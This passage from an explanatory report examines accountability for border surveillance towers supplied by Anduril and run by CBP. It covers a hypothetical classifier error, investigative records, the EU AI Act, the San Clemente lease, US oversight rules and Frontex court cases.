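After journalists mapped deaths near its towers, Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers once they are delivered. That gives CBP much of the responsibility, because it decides who handles the alerts and whether a patrol goes out. It also has a say in where the cameras point. When city officials in San Clemente, California, raised concerns about residents' privacy, CBP said it would configure a proposed tower to avoid scanning residential areas, according to EFF. Anduril had already written in 2019 that its customer decided what the data could be used for, and that the company used the data only for technical support.

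But operating a tower is different from designing its classifier. Neither the reported statement nor the 2019 answers specify who sets the detection threshold, who approves new software or what Anduril tells CBP about known errors.

Anduril's involvement continues after delivery. HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry* describes more than seven years of work that included "delivery and sustainment" of hundreds of systems. After its long-range tower passed CBP's acceptance test in November 2024, Anduril assigned more software engineers to refine the tower's autonomous functions. ASDNews' *Anduril Deploys 300th Autonomous Surveillance Tower (AST)* (2024) reports that the company has worked with CBP to refine the technology since 2020. These accounts do not establish that Anduril installs new classifiers on towers already in use, but if it does,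 the delivery date is a poor place to divide responsibility.

Suppose the tower in the invented case passed its acceptance test in March with software that classed 1% of groups of people as animals. In June the supplier sends an update that halves false alarms from cattle but raises that error rate to 3%, and a death follows in July. The agency operates the tower throughout, but its share of the blame depends on what each party knew and did. If the supplier knew about the higher error rate and did not tell the agency, the supplier bears much of the blame. If it reported the change and the agency approved the update anyway, more of the blame belongs to the agency. If neither tested the update on groups of people, both were careless.

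The terms of a contract also affect how responsibility is divided. In 2019 the US Marine Corps hired Anduril to provide surveillance as a service at four bases. Chavez (2019), in *Anduril’s New Border Surveillance Contract With the US Marine Corps & CBP*, reports that the company was to install and maintain the equipment itself and train the staff. Under that arrangement, a claim that the customer operated the towers would do less to settle who was responsible for a harm. CBP, by contrast, appears to have bought ten early towers through a reseller, Govplace, whose duties an investigator would also have to check.

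The party to blame for a harm may not be legally liable for it. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over many policy decisions that the law leaves to officials, which could include where to build towers and how many operators to hire. A supplier may rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court limited claims over the design of military equipment. The supplier is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Courts have disagreed about whether this defence covers civilian equipment. It is also weaker for a stock product whose details the government did not choose, and GAO lists the tower programme as buying commercial off-the-shelf equipment with some integration work. The woman's family could therefore be unable to sue the agency,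 even if it was to blame, but still able to sue the supplier.

### Records an investigator would need

An investigator can divide responsibility only by reconstructing what the system did and what each person knew. There was no alert in this case, so a list of alerts would not be enough.

| Record | What it would reveal in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Alerts, with times and recipients | Nobody received a warning about the group |
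| Suppressed detections, with pictures and scores | The tower detected the group but scored it only 0.31 for "person" |
| Model versions, thresholds and approvals | Which software was running, and who had accepted it |
| Operator actions and waiting alerts | What the operator was doing and whether an alert would have waited |
| Tower faults and camera directions | Whether the equipment was working and where it was pointing |
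| Test results and messages about errors | Who knew that the classifier confused groups with cattle |

Suppressed detections are the easiest to overlook, and they need little storage. If each tower examines 2,000 objects a day and saves a 20-kilobyte picture and a 1-kilobyte entry for each, 830 towers produce about 13 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Keeping only the entries would take about 0.6 terabytes and avoid storing pictures of passers-by, but an investigator could not check whether the label was right.

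CBP usually keeps footage for no more than 30 days, which can pass before anyone finds the body, but according to the privacy document that EFF quotes, training data "should not be deleted". CBP could therefore keep images that improve the classifier after deleting those needed to investigate its mistakes. CBP said in 2020 that it would work with the National Archives on a schedule for deleting training data, but the archives told EFF they had no record of such discussions. Statutory rules could set a minimum retention period, and CBP could also preserve the records of every tower in range as soon as someone reports a death or a missing person.

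Records of deaths are incomplete. GAO found that CBP had not entered many cases into its own tracking system, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers*. Sources told the journalists that CBP had never audited deaths near its towers, although it could have done so since at least 2015.

People outside the agency face further obstacles. Rosenthal's *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands* (2026) describes how the artist Dylan Anthony Gonzales asked CBP for all the images that one tower had captured of him, giving the tower's exact coordinates and a three-hour period. A dead migrant's family will rarely have such precise information. Old versions of the software may be even harder to obtain. Bloomberg Law's *Anduril's Border Surveillance Tower Leads R&D Program Contracts* (2026) reports that DHS placed its December 2025 tower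 order under a federal research programme for small businesses. Suppliers in that programme normally keep rights in the software they develop, and the government cannot freely disclose it for 20 years. An agency can avoid some of these difficulties with a contract that requires the supplier to preserve every version and make it available to investigators.

An investigator could rerun the saved picture through those versions. If the March software scores the five walkers 0.58 for "person", enough for an alert, and the June update scores them 0.31, then the update was a cause of the missing alert. If the supplier had reported the higher error rate and an official approved the update the next day, much of the blame would fall on that official. The operator's log might also show a 50-minute queue. That would be a failing in the agency's staffing, but it would not have caused the woman's death,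 because an alert at two would still have reached the operator well before dawn, when she was hurt.

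## Legal limits, privacy and outside review

An investigator can re-analyze images from a surveillance tower only if the agency was required to keep them and must hand them over. The European Union has written detailed rules for border AI, but most of them do not apply until December 2027. The United States relies on constitutional case law, instructions from the White House budget office and any terms that landowners negotiate in their leases.

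### Being visible, recorded and identified

People are visible to a tower when they are somewhere its camera could see, recorded when the system stores a picture or track of them, and identified when someone can connect that record to a name.

Over a million people on the two sides of the US-Mexico border live within view of a surveillance tower, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Raw Story's *Trump’s surveillance towers can see into neighborhoods* (2026). The cameras can watch people leaving home, children on playgrounds and even the inside of a bedroom. The figure counts everyone the cameras could see, which is far more than the number they have filmed.

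Being visible to a camera can bother people even when they aren't being recorded. Rosenthal, who used to report from Marfa, Texas, 60 miles north of the Rio Grande, went to an open house where a Border Patrol agent demonstrated a new camera by zooming in on the nearby streets. It could pick out each pad of a backyard cactus and the sign at a petrol station half a mile away. Rosenthal's own house appeared on the screen. The agents said they mainly used such cameras in remote areas.

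A recording can identify someone without showing their face. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a US federal appeals court considered a police programme in which aircraft photographed about 90% of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day. People appeared only as blurred dots, and the police kept the pictures for 45 days. The court held that the programme needed a warrant because officers could follow a dot home and work out whose it was. The ruling binds courts in five eastern states, none of them on the Mexican border. Its reasoning would still create legal difficulties for an agency that stored the daily movements of everyone living near a surveillance tower, although it offers little guidance on a single track across empty desert.

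European data-protection law similarly treats information about a person as personal data if someone could reasonably identify that person, even if nobody has yet looked up the name. An image of a three-pixel figure on a hillside is probably not personal data, but it probably becomes personal data if the system tracks the figure to a front door.

### Permission to watch

GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024), a review of the technologies that DHS agencies use in public, explains that US law enforcement agencies generally need a warrant for surveillance where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. A person walking through open desert usually has no such expectation, so agents can generally scan a valley with a thermal camera without a warrant. People do have that expectation at home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to point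 a thermal imager at a house to learn what was happening inside.

Federal law also lets Border Patrol agents enter private land, though not homes, within 25 miles of the border without a warrant. But CBP needs a site to put up a tower, and EFF points out that many towers stand on city or county property, so an elected council has to approve a lease. In 2024 EFF and a local group, Imperial Valley Equity and Justice, campaigned against renewing the lease for a tower beside a public park. They lost narrowly, after a recall election removed two officials who had criticized the lease.

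### Which border systems the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not itself permit anyone to watch a border. It sets conditions for AI systems that other laws allow, and the strictest of these apply to uses it calls high-risk. Point 7 of its Annex III lists four such uses by or for public authorities in migration and border control:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessing the risk that a person poses, including a risk of irregular migration
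- helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
- "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except when checking travel documents

The last item covers a tower that reports an unknown person on a hillside. Because the Act uses "or", detecting someone is enough, even without identifying them.

The rules may not apply to some equipment on the same mast. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from its inputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The definition probably excludes a radar that raises an alarm whenever an echo moves faster than a set speed, but it covers the neural network that labels the resulting picture.

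A maker could also use an exception in Article 6 for systems that perform only a preparatory task and pose no significant risk. It might argue that the tower only prepares a decision that an operator makes. This argument is weak for any tower that discards low-scoring detections, because the software has already chosen which detections the operator sees. The exception also requires that the system not materially influence the outcome of decisions.

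Software that monitors boats is harder to classify. A system that flags a drifting vessel detects the vessel rather than the people aboard. The item on risk assessment covers risks posed by a person, which does not obviously include a ship. The EU's own maritime alerts could therefore fall outside point 7, even though the decisions that follow concern the people on the boat.

| System | Does point 7 apply? | Main uncertainty |
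|---|---|---|
| Tower whose neural network reports people | Yes | Whether the maker can claim the exception for preparatory tasks |
| Drone that launches on an alert and films people | Yes, for the software that finds people | Which rules govern the flight |
| Army surveillance system lent to border police | Yes, once the police use it for border control | Whether the government calls the work national security |

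EU civil aviation law does not cover aircraft doing border control work for a member state, unless that state chooses to apply it. A drone's software for finding people may therefore have to meet EU rules, while national rules set how close the drone can fly to a house.

Article 2 excludes systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. According to the preamble, a military system used even temporarily for law enforcement or public security comes under the Act, and its user must ensure that it complies. A government could argue that guarding the border is itself a matter of national security. The EU Court of Justice has rejected a similar argument in cases on communications data, holding in 2020 that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Anyone wishing to challenge the use of a military system would still first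 have to learn that the army had lent it.

None of these duties binds a border agency yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Slovenia's communications regulator (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* names border control among the postponed uses and explains that technical standards and official guidelines were not ready.

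The deadline may be even later for systems already in use. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make those systems comply.

### Limits on use and the San Clemente tower

San Clemente is a city of 62,000 people on the California coast, about 75 miles from the border. CBP wants to put an Anduril tower on a ridge there to look for pangas, the small open boats that smugglers use. The site is 1.5 miles inland, so much of the city lies between the camera and the beach. Based on photographs from CBP, EFF thinks the tower is a long-range model that could see up to nine miles.

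San Clemente proposed a lease that would ban surveillance of its neighbourhoods. In November 2025 Councilman Zhen Wu asked staff to spell out privacy protections in the lease, according to Voice of OC's *San Clemente Eyes Installing Border Patrol Cameras to Look for Panga Boats* (2025). Wu also asked whether the project might conflict with SB 54, a state law that limits local help with immigration enforcement. The city attorney could not say for certain because no court had dealt with such a case.

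CBP rejected the ban, saying that the tower's purpose was specifically maritime and that the agency would configure the system to avoid scanning homes. But if smugglers landed and moved through a neighbourhood, the system might keep tracking them. Ruling this out would be "contrary to the spirit and intent of the deployment", according to the city staff's report, which EFF quotes.

CBP had a practical reason to track people past the tideline, since a tower that stopped there would lose a boat's passengers just as agents on land could reach them. That justifies a narrow exception, but CBP refused any contractual limit. The lease could have allowed tracking in the city only when the track began at sea, and required CBP to log each case. A promise about configuration is much weaker than a lease term because CBP can change a setting without asking anyone.

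The city also wanted a representative to see the system in use. According to Voice of OC (2026), CBP replied that the interface was proprietary and required special clearance to view, though staff said CBP could occasionally share screenshots. These would show where the camera pointed only at moments CBP chose. A log of camera directions would be better evidence, and CBP could release it without showing the interface or anyone's picture.

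On 20 January 2026 the council approved the lease by three votes to one, with one abstention. The lease runs for five years, with three five-year renewal options, and CBP pays the city a single fee of $10, according to Farzan in *San Clemente approves controversial Border Patrol agreement to deploy coastal surveillance cameras*. City officials acknowledged that panga landings within the city had not increased.

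At least 20 residents spoke, and most opposed the plan. Councilman Mark Enmeier, who voted against it, feared CBP might later add facial recognition. Mayor Rick Loeffler, who had worked in law enforcement for 37 years, thought public safety outweighed privacy. The vote authorised the city manager to sign the lease. In April, EFF still described CBP as seeking the city's permission, and local groups had called a public meeting about the tower.

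San Clemente had more bargaining power than most places under surveillance because it owned the site, but it still did not get an enforceable limit on where the camera may be pointed. Someone who lives beside a tower on federal or private land would not even have had a vote.

### Human oversight in the two sets of rules

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not limit how many surveillance towers one operator can oversee or require anyone to watch live pictures.

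Article 14 also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as relying too much on a system's output. That wording fits an operator who accepts every alert better than one who assumes nobody is there because there was no alert.

Article 14 contains a narrow exception for border control. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers it disproportionate, but the rest of Article 14 still applies. The two-person requirement does not cover a tower that detects people without identifying them.

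The Act's rules on information may help more with missed detections than its rules on oversight. A maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and describe foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A maker that knew its classifier mistook groups of people for cattle would have to tell the buyer. A public agency must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. But the maker itself checks that border systems of this kind comply, and no outside body has to test them.

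In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. A 2024 OMB memorandum, cited in GAO's review that year, called for impact assessments and continued monitoring. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which keeps special requirements for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

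Under M-25-21, AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. An alert from a tower at night is often the only reason a patrol sets out, so there is a good case that the towers qualify. Under the earlier rules, DHS did not class similar CBP software as "rights-impacting" in its inventory, because an agent reviews the output. That reasoning should carry less weight now, since AI can be high-impact under M-25-21 whether or not a person oversees the decision.

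A paper on European borders by Yang and colleagues uses "automated decision-making" both for computers that decide alone and for those that advise an official who then decides. Adding a reviewer can take a system out of the stricter category under the DHS approach, but not out of automated decision-making as Yang and colleagues define it.

### Records, and the rules for handling them

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the agency using them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. CBP usually keeps tower footage for no more than 30 days. If a hiker finds a body ten weeks after the person died, a European investigator should still have the log, while CBP would probably have deleted the footage. However, the log may contain no images. It must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not specify whether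 these include detections that the software suppressed.

Makers must also report serious incidents to the national authorities. If someone dies and the maker establishes or suspects a link with the system, the maker must report it within ten days of learning of the death. This should work well if a robot hits someone, but it is less likely to work if a tower labels a person as an animal, because nobody will suspect a link until they look for one.

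In the United States, GAO checked whether the policies for DHS staff on using each technology addressed six privacy protections that DHS had adopted in 2008. The right-hand column shows how each protection applies to a tower.

| Protection | What a tower operator would need to know |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Whether to save pictures of houses in view |
| Purpose | Whether a camera meant for boats may follow someone in town |
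| Sharing | Whether the local police may have the footage |
| Security | Who may open the live video |
| Retention | When to delete a picture |
| Accountability | Who checks for misuse |

CBP's policies for surveillance towers, tethered balloons and ground sensors addressed none of the six protections, as EFF noted when GAO published its findings in December 2024. GAO's standard was lenient, since it gave credit if a policy discussed a protection "to any degree" or referred to a more general policy that did. CBP's policy for visible body-worn cameras addressed all six, so the agency can write better rules.

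The result does not prove that operators misused the towers. CBP replied that staff could read its published privacy impact assessments, which describe how it intends to protect people. GAO found this inadequate. The assessments are public, so they may leave out sensitive details that an operator needs. Some do not name the systems they cover, and one assessment may cover several technologies.

CBP agreed to address the six protections in its policies and expected to finish by November 2025. GAO still lists the recommendation as open but says it will update the entry once it has confirmed what CBP did, so CBP may have done some of the work already.

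### The offices that check the border agency

GAO also asked whether DHS examined its surveillance technologies for bias. Even a tower that doesn't identify people can affect communities unequally, depending on where it is placed. Several experts told GAO that placement decisions could weigh more heavily on some groups. For example, EFF found that an Anduril tower beside an RV park in Mission, Texas, could not view the border without also capturing the community, and that two churches were within its view.

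In 2024, DHS was developing bias checks for AI but had no plans for similar checks on its other surveillance equipment. Its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties did not know all the technologies in use, and officials said it had not done a full civil-rights impact assessment for a decade. GAO recommended that the office assess new and existing technologies. DHS agreed at first, but in June 2025 it asked GAO to drop the recommendations because it had sent layoff notices to the office's staff. GAO refused, noting that the law provides for the head of that office.

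DHS also closed the office that supervised its large purchases, the Office of Program Accountability and Risk Management (PARM). According to the October 2025 memorandum dissolving the office, this would reduce duplication and make oversight more efficient. PARM had run the process DHS used to decide whether a programme could move to its next stage. It was also due to manage a new way of setting requirements, after DHS in 2024 suspended the council that had done this work.

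DHS spread PARM's duties across its management directorate. The chief procurement officer would track programmes, and each agency would be mainly responsible for overseeing its own requirements. In January 2026, officials could not tell GAO which office would decide whether a programme had broken its cost or schedule limits. By May, the chief procurement officer was setting up a division for managing acquisition programmes, which restores part of PARM's work.

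This matters more for the towers than for most purchases because they had no approved limits. CBP officials had proposed a simpler approval process without the affordability analysis or the annual update of the programme's goals. They said this would let them adjust the number and type of towers to their needs and budget. The simpler process would also give outsiders fewer fixed measures for judging a programme that is growing to about 2,300 towers.

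### Disclosure and requests for footage

The EU will keep a register of high-risk AI systems, but entries for border control will go into a secure section open only to the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems. Those authorities are usually data-protection regulators, which have experience investigating governments. Journalists and the public will not be able to check there whether a border force has registered its surveillance towers.

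The public US inventory lists dozens of AI uses at CBP but contains no footage. A person has to request footage under the Freedom of Information Act, as Dylan Anthony Gonzales did when he asked for a tower's images of himself. Rosenthal reports that Gonzales photographs surveillance towers from the ground and displays the requests beneath the pictures.

The request is a demanding test because the requester told CBP exactly where and when to search. Few people stand near a surveillance tower and photograph it, so an employee with the footage could probably find the right man. If CBP answered that it had no such images, the tower might never have detected him, it might have detected him and discarded the result, or CBP might have deleted the recording on schedule. The requester could not tell which had happened, although the first would be a failure of detection and the last a success for privacy.

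Other laws offer limited help. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets US citizens and permanent residents see many federal records about themselves, but only if the agency retrieves those records by a name or other personal identifier. CBP files tower images by event, according to its privacy document. A person's right to see what the system recorded is therefore weaker when the system holds less information about who they are.

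Under Europe's general data-protection rules, an organisation that cannot identify the people in its data need not collect more information just to answer their requests, although those people can supply details that identify them. Police and border authorities can also restrict people's access to their data to protect operations.

Agencies can refuse to release footage even when they plainly recorded it. The Border Chronicle's *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes how reporters from two news outlets walked up to an integrated fixed tower on public land in Arizona, and the camera quickly turned toward them. They asked for footage from that day, and CBP denied the request. US law lets agencies withhold records that would reveal law enforcement techniques. This is a reasonable ground for concealing a camera's blind spots, but a weaker one for withholding footage of reporters who knew the camera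 was pointed at them.

### What claimants against Frontex have had to prove

Yang and colleagues see risks from automated systems at Europe's borders in three areas: privacy, discrimination and the right to an effective remedy. Frontex is the best test case for the right to a remedy, because people have sued the agency for damages. A claimant has to show that Frontex acted unlawfully, that they suffered actual damage and that the unlawful conduct caused it.

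A Syrian family reached Greece in October 2016 and said they wanted asylum, but within two weeks they were on a flight to Turkey that Frontex had helped to organise. They sued Frontex for about €136,000. The claim initially failed on causation when the EU's General Court ruled in *WS and Others v Frontex* in September 2023 that Frontex only supports return flights and that member states decide whom to return. The case did not involve sensors, but the court's argument resembles a supplier's defence that the customer operates the surveillance towers.

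Alaa Hamoudi's case concerned surveillance much more directly. Hamoudi, a Syrian, said that Greek officers had seized him and other asylum seekers on the island of Samos in April 2020 and set them adrift on a raft, and that a Frontex plane flew over while they were at sea. His evidence included his own statement, a press investigation and images from videos. In December 2023 the General Court found this plainly insufficient to prove that he had been there and suffered the damage he alleged.

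On 18 December 2025 the EU Court of Justice set aside both decisions and sent the cases back. In Hamoudi's case, it held that the General Court had required too much proof. People pushed back at sea can rarely gather evidence, while Frontex may hold relevant information. A claimant therefore needs only prima facie evidence, enough to make the account credible unless someone rebuts it. The General Court must then investigate and can ask Frontex for information. In the family's case, the Court of Justice held that Frontex has its own duties to protect fundamental rights on joint return flights, including checking that a return decision exists for each person.

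Neither ruling found Frontex liable, but the change in the burden of proof matters for surveillance because a plane's video could confirm or disprove an account like Hamoudi's within minutes. Before that change, a claimant could lose for lack of evidence that Frontex might have had in its own archive. The court can now seek that evidence, provided that Frontex recorded the flight and kept the recording.

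People who ask for such records without suing for damages have had less success. In 2019 the General Court let Frontex withhold the names and types of ships in a Mediterranean operation from two activists, Luisa Izuzquiza and Arne Semsrott, accepting that smugglers could use the details. The activists then had to pay part of Frontex's legal costs. The rescue group Sea-Watch later sought records of a Frontex flight near an interception by Libyan forces in July 2021. In April 2024 the court largely upheld Frontex's refusal, but ruled against the agency over more than 100 photographs it had not dealt with properly.

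Claimants sometimes win with their own evidence. In January 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *A.R.E. v. Greece* that Greece had unlawfully sent a Turkish woman back across the Evros river. While in Greece, she had sent her location and videos to other people. The court rejected a similar claim by an Afghan man in *G.R.J. v. Greece* because he had not produced enough evidence that he had been in Greece and that officers had removed him. The outcomes may have differed because she had a phone with a signal, even though the government has many cameras around the Evros.

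An ombudsman can see more than most claimants can but has limited power. Emily O'Reilly's staff inspected internal Frontex documents about the *Adriana*, but the European Ombudsman can only recommend changes, not award compensation. Access to records also doesn't help if nobody made them. The Greek coastguard said its crew had not filmed its operation around the *Adriana* because they were busy with the rescue.

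In the United States, people who challenge surveillance or the conduct of border agents often face obstacles before a court looks at the evidence. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could not challenge secret surveillance because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. A family whose bedroom faces a surveillance tower has a stronger case, but would still want footage that CBP is likely to withhold. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court barred a man from suing a Border Patrol agent for damages under the Constitution over alleged excessive force. It suggested that he could complain to the Border Patrol instead, which would then investigate its own agent.
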